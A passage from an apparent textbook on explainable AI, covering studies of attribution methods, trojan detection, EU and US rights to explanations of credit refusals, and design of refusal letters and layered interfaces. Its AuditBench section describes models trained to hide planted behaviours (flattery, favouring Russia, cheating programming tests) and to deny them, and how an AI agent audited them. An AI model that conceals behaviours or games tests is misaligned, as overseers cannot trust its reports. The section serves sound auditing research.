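Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. Some saw heat maps from SmoothGrad. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen in advance affects the output, or the training images that had most influenced it. A control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

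| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Model with shortcut, no warning | Model with shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, the explanations made people somewhat less willing to recommend the faulty model, but no group clearly rejected it. With a warning, only the group that used TCAV clearly rejected it. Someone has to name a concept before TCAV can test for it, so the method is better for confirming a suspected fault than for finding one nobody suspects.

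*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposed a score for comparing different types of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues' own results are partly consistent with this. For images of hands without the tag, three of the four attribution methods gave noticeably different maps for the faulty network and a sound one (similarities of 0.35 to 0.39). However, a developer rarely has a sound copy of the model to compare against, and a difference between two maps does not identify the shortcut.

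*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that the usefulness of a local explanation also depends on which cases people look at. For example, heat maps of images without the tag would not help a developer find it, no matter how many the developer looked at.

### Synthetic images and planted triggers

Feature synthesis avoids this dependence on existing images by building an input that produces a chosen output, much like activation maximisation. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared it with attribution by planting 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a deliberate fault that makes a specific trigger produce a wrong output. For example, a smiley emoji made the classifier label almost any picture as a bullfrog, and a fork sometimes made it label one as a cicada. Accuracy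 on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would have given little sign of the faults.

In a test of 16 attribution methods on pictures that already contained a trigger patch, most had difficulty locating the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

Nine synthesis methods generated pictures of the triggers without access to the triggers themselves. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On average, people picked correctly no more than half the time with any single method. They did best when shown the pictures from all nine methods together, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as by giving it the texture of wood.

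Images synthesised for the output unit also helped people more than images for ten internal units that strongly affected it. Casper and colleagues suggest that several units together usually detect a trigger, and that images for single units contain many irrelevant details. This is a weakness of choosing a few units without knowing what to look for, so internal visualisation could still help a developer who already suspects a particular fault.

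The two parts of the study used different measures, so they do not show exactly how much better synthesis is. They do show that synthesis can reveal a trigger that is missing from the image, which an attribution heat map cannot highlight. A real developer would have a harder task, because there would be no list of eight options and networks tend to learn natural faults less strongly than planted trojans. These experiments used image classifiers from before 2023, and newer methods may do better.

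### Hidden behaviours in language models

A language model's fault may be a behaviour that appears only in certain conversations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 such behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and cheating on programming tests. It trained in each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents that described the behaviour. It then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models.

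The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another language model to write many varied prompts:

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
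| Continuing plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose opening words are fixed, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The last row shows one of five tools that used the model's internals. For models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

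A sparse autoencoder did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only one of 16 runs with chat alone. The autoencoder showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight runs. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that used generated prompts. The researchers had used this model while developing their tools, so all these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

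In another case, the autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming problems. These were closely related to the planted behaviour of writing code that passed only the given tests. The agent asked general questions about programming and did not find the cheating. A good label is therefore of limited use unless the investigator can turn it into the right test.

*AuditBench* is good evidence that a developer should begin by asking the model many varied questions and use that as the baseline for judging any internal tool. It is weaker evidence about internal methods in general, because its main results come from one base model with narrow, planted faults and a fairly small investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect better agents to need less help with their tools.

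### When developers trust the tools too much

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists used two popular tools, SHAP and InterpretML, to find common problems in models and data. They closely observed 11 data scientists, surveyed 197, and found that data scientists tended to over-trust the tools. InterpretML displayed a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its graphs show the model's actual rule. Better approximations alone would therefore probably not solve this problem.

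Some people make the opposite mistake and hardly use the explanations. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because its predictions were wrong. When the model relied on the background, most noticed that the heat map highlighted unexpected areas, yet some still recommended the model. Researchers who count only the final decisions could credit the explanations for the first result and miss the problem in the second.

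AI investigators can over-trust tools too. In *AuditBench*, some agents could read summaries of test conversations that another program had held with the model. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of their runs, they pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that the chat-only agents almost never raised. Adjusting activations to make models more honest caused a similar problem. The models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents then investigated those faults.

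Three habits can reduce these errors. Before looking at an explanation, a developer can write down what it should look like if the model is sound, which makes it harder to explain away a surprise afterwards. The team can also mix in explanations from a model known to be sound and hide which model produced each one. It can also plant a shortcut in a copy of its model and ask colleagues who don't know about it to find it with their usual tools. If they fail, finding nothing wrong with the real model is only weak evidence that it is sound.

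## Writing an explanation for people who did not build the model

A developer who is unsure about an explanation can run the network again, but a refused applicant usually gets a single letter. The applicant has to use that letter to decide whether to correct a mistake, change something and reapply, or object. Many countries also have laws about what the applicant must be told.

### What the law requires

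In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

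An expert advising the court in Vienna thought the claimant should receive her data, the formula, the value of each factor in her case, and the ranges of data that lead to the same value. The Court of Justice held instead that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. However complex the model is, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used.

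The ruling also supports the use of counterfactuals. According to the Court of Justice, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the customer the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. The ruling does not make every counterfactual sufficient, or settle how many a company must give or how it should choose them. The purpose of the right offers some guidance, because the explanation must enable people to give their point of view and contest the decision. An applicant who learns only that a lower debt would have led to approval cannot tell that the lender has also recorded a missed payment that never happened.

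A company cannot refuse to explain just by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a trade association, notes that high-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision using a network's output.

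The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied on paper since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left Article 86 unchanged but postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit scoring and similar systems as high-risk. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it probably has little effect before then. Systems already in use by that date generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A court could read these provisions differently.

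*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the consumer federation BEUC, argues that an explanation under Article 86 should reveal possible violations of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that people can complain about them. It also proposes that companies explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. These are proposals for official guidelines. This much information would be hard to fit into a short letter, so a company could put the evidence about oversight and testing in a separate document.

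In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons. Telling them they missed a qualifying score is not enough. In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that lenders with complex models have the same duty and may not pick a reason from the sample form if it is not the real one. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check that a circular is still in effect before relying on it. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it would remain if either circular were withdrawn.

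However, the official commentary on Regulation B does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice listing "missed payment" and "high debt" could therefore be acceptable from either lender, although it does not show whether the refusal required both.

### Two refusal letters

A useful refusal letter states the decision, the model's part in it, the data, the main reasons, what would change the outcome, what the explanation does not cover and how to object. To write one for the two lenders, we need some invented details. A missed payment is recent if it happened in the past 12 months, and debt is high if it exceeds 35% of yearly income. The applicant missed a payment on 10 March 2026, earns €30,000 a year and owes €12,000. Lender A could write:

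> We have refused your application for a loan of €5,000. A computer program made this decision, and none of our staff reviewed it. The program used two facts about you. Your credit record shows that you missed a card payment on 10 March 2026, and you owe €12,000, which is 40% of your yearly income of €30,000. We refuse a loan if the applicant has missed a payment in the past 12 months and also owes more than 35% of their yearly income. If only one of these had been true of you, we would have approved the loan. If your income and our rules stay the same, we would approve a new application once you owe €10,500 or less, or after 10 March 2027 if you have not missed another payment. You need to meet only one of these conditions. This letter is not an assessment of whether you can afford the loan or a prediction of what another lender would decide. If either fact is wrong, you can send us proof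 and we will correct it. You can also ask one of our staff to review the decision, tell us why you disagree, or complain to the data protection authority.

Lender B can use the same letter, except for the third and fourth paragraphs:

> We refuse a loan if the applicant has missed a payment in the past 12 months or owes more than 35% of their yearly income. Both are true of you. Paying off your debt will not lead to approval while your missed payment is less than 12 months old. We would approve a new application after 10 March 2027 if you owe €10,500 or less by then and have not missed another payment.

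A lender that copied its reasons from an attribution chart would write something much less useful. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each factor 0.5 at both lenders, which becomes "half missed payment, half debt". Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weight" was a similar explanation, and an Austrian court had already found it insufficient before the case reached the Court of Justice. The table compares it with other sentences a lender might use:

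| Sentence in the letter | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| "The refusal was half due to your missed payment and half due to your debt." | True | True |
| "We would have approved the loan if you had owed less." | True | False |
| "We would have approved the loan if you had owed less and had not missed a payment." | True, but asks for more than necessary | True |
| "Either of these facts is enough for a refusal." | False | True |

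Suppose the applicant reads the first sentence and pays off the debt, leaving only the missed payment. Lender A approves the new application and lender B refuses it. The sentence was true in both letters, but at lender B the applicant may have spent €12,000 without getting any closer to a loan before March 2027.

With a larger network, nobody can read the rule from a formula, but a developer can still check the letter's wording. If the letter gives four main reasons, the developer can leave the feature behind each one as it is or change it to an acceptable value, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Running the network on all 16 shows which changes would be enough for approval, alone or together. If no combination leads to approval, some other feature also matters and the letter is incomplete. The result depends on the values the developer substitutes, so the letter should state them, as lender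 A's does with €10,500. A search for counterfactuals can suggest suitable values.

The letter need not mention gradients or unit labels, because an applicant cannot act on them. Anyone who wants more detail can find it on the screens that accompany the letter.

### An experiment with 124 graduate students

Knowing how to use explanation software does not make someone good at writing for the public. In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) asked 124 students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning to explain a medical device. Most had worked as software engineers or data scientists.

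The imaginary device was a smartphone with a special lens that nurses or volunteers could take to mobile clinics and patients' homes. It used a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender to rate diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The researchers supplied a trained network that students could use. The students had about eight hours to design web pages with a general explanation of the system and two explanations of individual results, and to write about how well the explanations complied with a policy.

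The researchers assigned each student one of six policies at random. The short version was a single sentence that asked for clear, timely and accessible explanations, among other things. The long version added a list of requirements, including one for language at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13 or 14) in documents for untrained users. The policies also differed in their stated purpose:

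| Purpose | Students with the short policy | Students with the long policy |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 17 | 20 |
| Effective collaboration between people and AI | 24 | 17 |
| Preserving people's dignity | 26 | 20 |

Most students said they were writing for people without technical training, with 81% naming doctors, nurses or similar professionals among their intended readers and 48% naming patients. Yet their general explanations looked like reports to other data scientists. Of the 124, 79% gave Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and 59% included a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model mistakes one rating for another. Only about half described what the model was for. For individual results, 98% highlighted parts of the photograph, often without saying how to interpret the picture.

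Abba Omar and colleagues scored the students' work against nine of the policy's requirements. They found that 82% of students gave some evidence of accuracy and 68% explained individual results clearly enough for at least a machine learning expert to follow. Only 2% gave explanations that were clear and accessible to the intended readers.

The long policy helped where it listed specific information to include. Students who had it were more likely to mention limitations, ways to reduce them, the use of personal data and how to report harm, although most still left these out. It did not make the writing clearer. So few students wrote clearly that the experiment could hardly have detected a small improvement, though it would have detected a large one. The stated purpose made no detectable difference, except that students who read about collaboration were more likely to discuss limitations.

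Students may have treated the policy as a checklist, which would explain this pattern. A checklist can remind a writer to mention limitations, but clear writing depends on every sentence and on knowing the reader. The policy often failed even as a checklist. The first sentence of every policy required students to name the organisation responsible for the device, but almost nobody did, perhaps partly because the device was imaginary and had no maker.

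The researchers identified four kinds of failure. A few students misunderstood the software, including one who printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Others wrote notes that only they or another expert could follow. More often, students gave the same explanation to readers with different needs, such as nurses and patients. Finally, most students ignored how people would use the device. For example, most did not warn that the model was least reliable when it gave a rating of 2.

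Based on what the researchers expected from a good explanation, a patient with a rating of 2 might read: "The photograph shows signs of eye damage from diabetes. The program rated it 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. It makes more mistakes with this rating than with others, so please see an eye doctor." The nurse would also need to know how to arrange the appointment and what to do if the photograph is blurred, but neither the nurse nor the patient needs a confusion matrix.

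Students were also poor judges of their own writing. Of the 31 who claimed to have evidence that their explanations were clear, the researchers agreed with two. One argued that the language was very plain because the text explained what a confusion matrix was. None of the students provided a readability score, even though this is quick to calculate. A common one, the Flesch–Kincaid grade, is

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

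The sentence "Your missed payment and your high debt each counted for half" has 11 words and 13 syllables, so its grade is 4.29 + 13.95 − 15.59, or about 2.6. It meets the eighth-grade requirement but would still mislead lender B's applicant. A readability score can detect difficult wording, but not whether an explanation leaves out what the reader needs to know.

The 2% figure has several limitations. The researchers, not patients or nurses, judged the explanations, and they acknowledge that knowing the subject may have made them stricter than ordinary readers. The students had no training in medical communication, and their grades depended on discussing compliance rather than achieving it. Some also compared their policies with one another. The researchers note that working developers would probably know more about the subject and have more contact with users, so the results may not apply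 to them.

Abba Omar and colleagues recommend giving each writer one particular reader to write for, having them revise their drafts after criticism, and testing the result on a real user. They also think policies need to come with training or enforcement. They did not test these remedies in their experiment, but the remedies address the faults they found better than a longer list of requirements would.

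### Exact values or ranges

The writer of an explanation also chooses whether a counterfactual gives an exact value or a range. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in an online experiment with 236 people, who estimated house prices with help from a model. One group saw only the model's predictions. The others also saw either SHAP scores, a counterfactual with exact values, or a counterfactual with ranges. The counterfactuals showed what changes would have lowered the predicted price by €50,000, such as a smaller living area. Each range covered a tenth of the feature's full scale.

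The experiment had three parts. Participants first estimated the true prices of 20 houses while they could see the model's prediction and explanation. For another 20 houses, they estimated both the true price and the model's prediction, and saw the answers and explanation only afterwards. For the last 30, they chose whether to rely on the model or on their own estimate.

In the first part, only the group with ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations. Its errors were lower by 0.164 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.123 for exact values and 0.097 for SHAP scores. Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are superior, but this goes further than their results, because the gap between ranges and exact values was only 0.041 and they found no significant differences between the three types of explanation. In the second part, no explanation significantly helped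 people predict what the model would do. This matters for a refusal letter because an applicant planning to reapply needs to make that kind of prediction.

People who had seen ranges also relied on the model more often in the third part, except when three of the ten features were hidden. This greater reliance probably helped in this experiment, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. Relying more on a model does not always help, though, and the researchers did not test whether people would rely less on a worse one.

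The study is therefore weak evidence that ranges are easier to understand. A better reason to use them in a letter is that people rarely reach an exact target. The range "€10,500 or less" still applies to an applicant who gets their debt down to €9,800. But every value in the range must lead to approval. If a letter gives ranges for two features, the developer should check combinations of values from both, because the network may approve each change separately but refuse them together.

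Readers' stated preferences are only a partial guide. Röber and colleagues report that people's ratings consistently favour counterfactuals, while studies that measured understanding had mixed results. According to Abba Omar and colleagues, people asked what they want to know about a model tend not to want technical detail, which they expect not to understand. They are more interested in whether a company used a model, what data it used and whether outsiders have audited it. The two refusal letters cover the model and the data but not audits, so a lender that has had an audit could add a sentence on who carried it out and what they checked.

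## Building an interface with layers for different readers

An applicant can learn enough from a refusal letter to correct a mistake or reapply, but a loan officer or developer investigating the same refusal needs more detail. A layered explanation serves all of them by starting with a short summary that readers can expand. The layers must not contradict each other, which takes some care because lenders change their models and because correct answers to different questions can look inconsistent.

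### One stored decision behind every layer

Suppose lender A refuses the applicant from the letters, who earns €30,000 and owes €12,000, on 1 October 2026. The letter says that a debt of €10,500 or less would lead to approval. A month later, the lender lowers its limit for high debt from 35% to 30% of income. The applicant then enters €10,000 in the lender's what-if form and gets another refusal, because the form runs the new version of the network, whose limit is €9,000. Each answer is right for one version, but the applicant has no way of knowing that.

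The lender can prevent this by saving one record when it makes the decision and producing every layer from it. The record would contain:

- the applicant's data, the source of each fact, and the inputs the network received, (1,1)
- the version of the network, its limits for "recent" and "high", and its output
- the outputs for the other three combinations of the two factors
- the attributions, with their method and baseline, and the unit's activation
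- whether a member of staff reviewed the decision, and how the applicant can challenge it

The form would then run the stored version. If the rules have changed since, it should also show the current version's answer, labelled as current, because the new rules will apply to a new application.

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes a test for such records. Someone who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what they may rely on it for, work it out again and challenge it. The record must also be true. Brandes intends the test for decisions that require judgement, but it also suits a loan refusal.

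Software can check only part of this. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records and ran a standard format check on them. The check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule and limits were empty. A lender should therefore also rerun the network on the stored inputs and compare the outputs. Neither check would reveal that the missed payment never happened, so the applicant also has to see the data.

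*Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, also argues for a shared record rather than a separate explanation for each audience. A developer and a regulator can read the same attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything, because they have different questions. The paper recommends that the record give each legitimate question a separate, labelled answer about the same decision, and keep the differences between the answers visible.

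At lender B, those differences include a gradient of 0 and an integrated-gradients score of 0.5 for the same debt. It is better to show both, labelling the 0 "effect of a slight change" and the 0.5 "share of the difference from an applicant with neither factor". Different readers can still have different screens. Separate documents are easier to adapt to each reader than a single shared one, but somebody has to keep them consistent. Separate screens that draw on one record are also easy to adapt, and they avoid that problem.

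Readers can only get an answer from a record if the necessary information reaches it. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) call a system transparent to someone to the degree that its structure allows their legitimate questions to be answered. Those questions follow from the person's rights and duties. They studied a recruitment tool before a municipality introduced it, when the supplier and the municipality each had only part of the information. Answering "Why was the candidate rejected?" requires information about the whole process, including what the recruiters do with the tool's output. Similarly, a lender that buys its network may be unable to show a loan officer the test results unless its contract requires the supplier to provide them.

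### Four layers for the two lenders

The table outlines an interface for lender B. Lender A's would differ mainly in the rule and the answers the form gives.

| Layer | What it shows | What it leaves out | How it says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's summary | The decision, the two facts, the rule, what would lead to approval and how to object | How the network computes its output and how well it works for other people | "This page explains only our decision about you." |
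| Reasons and what-if form | The source of each fact and the output for values the applicant enters | Future changes to the rules, and whether a change is possible or wise | "This is what our program would have decided on 1 October 2026." |
| Loan officer's view | The distance from each limit, similar cases and known weaknesses | Whether this refusal is correct | "We have no repayment record for applicants with both factors." |
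| Developer's view | Attributions, unit activations, results for groups of applicants and the model version | The applicant's name, and whether the rule is fair or lawful | A label beside each score with its method, its baseline and the question it answers |

The summary can repeat the letter. The form needs only a few fields, such as debt, income and the date of a new application. If the applicant enters a lower debt and lender B's form still shows a refusal, it should list the missed payment as the remaining reason.

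For a larger network, the form also has to state the limits of its answer, because a counterfactual can fail if other features change or the applicant overshoots the target. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "explanation card" that states these limits after the provider has tested them on the model.

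One card, from a model trained on German credit data, is for an applicant with no savings. According to the card, saving 100 Deutschmarks would lead to approval, and so would saving more, but only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. A new job or another dependant could also change the result. The provider has to find these conditions so that the applicant doesn't have to guess them. Such a card can also alert a loan officer to a strange rule.

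The loan officer's view should show how close the case is to a limit, so that the officer can see at once whether it is worth asking for a payslip. This applicant's debt is 40% of recorded income, but it would be just under 35% if the real income were €34,300. Correcting that error would reverse lender A's decision but not lender B's.

Similar cases are harder to show honestly. Lender A approves people with one factor and later learns whether they repay. Lender B approves only people with neither factor, so it learns only about them. Both refuse everyone with both factors, so neither knows how many applicants like this one would have repaid. A screen listing 50 similar applicants, all refused, would seem to support the decision strongly, but it would only show that the network is consistent. To find out how many would repay, the lender would need repayment records for similar applicants from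 before it used the network, or a trial in which it approved some of them.

The officer's screen also needs clear divisions. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports that participants were confused when a display mixed probabilities, reasons and counterfactuals. It recommends separate areas for "what", "why" and "what if". This layout would work equally well for a loan decision.

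For lender B, the developer's view has to include the unit even though its activation is 0, with the label "neither factor present" and a note that the network refuses applications when this unit is off. The developer can also compare error rates for groups such as self-employed applicants or those under 25. Each rate should appear beside the number of people in the group, because a rate from 12 people is unreliable.

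### What belongs in the first view

Readers should be able to see essential information without clicking. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that warns people when a language model uses manipulative tactics. In early testing, people engaged less with a warning when it took more effort to open. The final design kept one mandatory notice and made later explanations optional. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) similarly reports that users often skipped long texts and read only the first sentence. At lender B, the warning that paying off the debt will not be enough therefore belongs near the top of the summary.

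There is less evidence on whether to present the remaining explanations one at a time or together. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, tested both approaches with DashAI, a program for training models without writing code. Its three explanations were a SHAP chart for one case, a ranking of features and a graph of each feature's average effect. Ten people worked through them in sequence and ten generated and analysed them together, with five novices and five experts in each group. The two groups' satisfaction did not differ significantly (p = 0.38).

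The study does not show that the order is unimportant, because with only ten people per group it could easily have missed a real difference, and satisfaction is not the same as understanding. The experts were more critical than the novices of how complete the explanations were, which is a modest reason to offer a deeper layer. Many layered designs are still plans. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026), for example, proposes a short summary with expandable detail but leaves building and testing it to future work.

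### Letting readers change the inputs

A what-if form takes more work to build than a page of fixed examples, and more time to use. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, measured what people gain from it. They asked 199 people to work out how an algorithm decided on applications to a master's programme. Some could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change, while others could only browse fixed profiles. Half of each group also saw a bar chart of how the details added up to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the details the algorithm considered. Everyone then answered 12 questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. The figures below come from the study's regression results:

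| Interface | Correct answers out of 12 | Extra minutes compared with the list |
|---|---|---|
| List only | 4.6 | – |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Fixed profiles and bar chart | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Adjustable profile | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Adjustable profile and bar chart | 7.5 | 7.1 |

Overall, people with adjustable profiles got about two more answers right than those with fixed ones and took 4.75 minutes longer. People shown the bar chart got about one more answer right but did not feel that they understood more. According to the paper's text, all four interfaces improved understanding significantly, but its table shows no significant gain for fixed profiles alone. Neither the interface nor better understanding changed people's trust in the algorithm.

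The comparison was not entirely fair to the fixed version, because people who can enter any values can also obtain more information. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tried to remove this advantage. Their 64 participants, all students of technical subjects, spent 30 minutes working out which of five unnamed features affected a model's output. Everyone could choose among ten cases and request new sets of counterfactuals as often as they liked. The groups differed only in who controlled the search settings, which determined how readily each feature changed and whether to leave it out:

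| Average result | Fixed settings | Settings varied by the software | Settings chosen by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Frustration (higher is worse) | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand (higher is worse) | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

Participants who chose their own settings explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they did not understand the model any better. They were also more frustrated and felt they understood it less. The task was simple and all groups scored high, which left little room for improvement. A study of this size could also have missed a small benefit.

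These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because even the group with fixed settings could keep requesting new counterfactuals. The two studies also tested different controls. Changing an applicant's details shows how the model responds, whereas changing a search setting affects which counterfactuals the software finds. This difference favours a form that lets the applicant enter a debt or a date, with the search settings shown only in the developer's view.

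The interface can also show several counterfactuals without adding controls. In a loan scenario studied in *Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems* (Bove, 2023), several counterfactuals were easier for non-experts to understand than one. Lender A should therefore show both ways to get approval, side by side.

### Menus or conversation

Readers with many questions may find it easier to type them than to look for the right tab. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) compared a chat system with a popular dashboard. Participants used each tool to answer five questions about a model that predicted diabetes, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient's prediction. They could also say that they could not determine the answer.

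| Group | Tool | Questions answered | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 health workers | Dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% |
| 45 health workers | TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| 13 machine learning professionals | Dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| 13 machine learning professionals | TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% |

The health workers got about 79% of all questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Their median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Part of the difference came from navigation. Almost half of their mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient, which required them to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the features themselves. A better menu might have prevented many of these errors.

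TalkToModel uses a language model only to translate the user's question into a command, such as "increase glucose by ten and predict again". Ordinary software then runs the command and puts the result into a prewritten sentence. This prevents invented numbers, but a mistranslated question would still get a fluent answer. The best translator in the study produced exactly the right command for between 64% and 77% of the test questions, depending on the dataset. Newer language models should do much better, but it is still useful for the reply to repeat the question as the software understood it. Lender B's reply could begin, "If you owed €10,000 and nothing else changed, …".

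Both tools contained the answer to every question, so the experiment did not test what people do when an explanation lacks the answer they need, as is common with real explanations.

### Nine interviews about missing answers

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, examined this situation by interviewing nine people with no training in machine learning. A network had scored an imaginary applicant, Alex, who wanted a higher credit card limit. Participants saw three explanations of the score, one at a time:

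- a feature attribution made with SHAP
- a counterfactual
- a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the output changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed

For each explanation, they had to say which features had affected the score most, whether a feature's current value had helped or hurt, what would happen if that value increased, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation gave enough information to answer all four questions.

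Participants usually understood the information an explanation contained. When it did not contain the answer they needed, they rarely noticed, and they worked one out from their own assumptions. Seven of the nine thought the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Four assumed that the sign and size of an attribution showed how changing the feature would affect the score. One of them concluded that features with negative attributions must have low values that Alex should raise, but a value can also count against an applicant because it is too high.

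All nine judged importance from the shape or steepness of the ICE curves. With Lender B, changing either factor alone leaves the refusal in place, so both curves are flat, and a reader who equates steepness with importance would wrongly conclude that neither factor mattered.

Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these errors. Participants tended to stick with a favourite explanation, taking the others as confirmation if they seemed to agree and ignoring them otherwise. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either. One participant still thought the features in the counterfactual were the important ones after reading about feature attribution, because the chatbot never explained why the counterfactual could not show importance.

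In 2025, two of the same researchers had proposed pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps. The interviews suggest that this is not enough once a reader has formed a wrong belief about one of the explanations, though nine people are too few to estimate how common each error is.

### Stating the scope and answering the question

The researchers then built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that corrects the misreading before it answers the question. Someone looking at ICE curves might ask which feature mattered most. The chatbot first explains that each curve shows how the score changes as one feature varies, not how much each feature contributed to the current score. It then shows a feature attribution, which measures those contributions. A language model identifies the mismatch using a prepared description of each explanation's purpose, workings and limits. As in TalkToModel,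 ordinary software computes the explanations.

Xuan and colleagues tested the system online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. About half saw feature attributions and the rest saw ICE curves. Within each half, one group got only a brief note on what the explanation communicates. A second group used a chatbot that stated only the explanation's scope, meaning why the explanation could not answer a question. A third used the full Explanation Navigator. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

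The researchers then took the chatbot away and asked everyone ten questions about two new applicants. Four were answerable from the explanation. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". People recognised these unanswerable questions this often:

| Explanation | Brief note | Scope statement | Scope statement and second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
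| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

All the differences between groups were statistically significant. Compared with the brief note, the full system raised recognition by 37 percentage points for feature attribution and 44 for ICE curves. The second explanation accounted for 16 of the 37 points and 26 of the 44.

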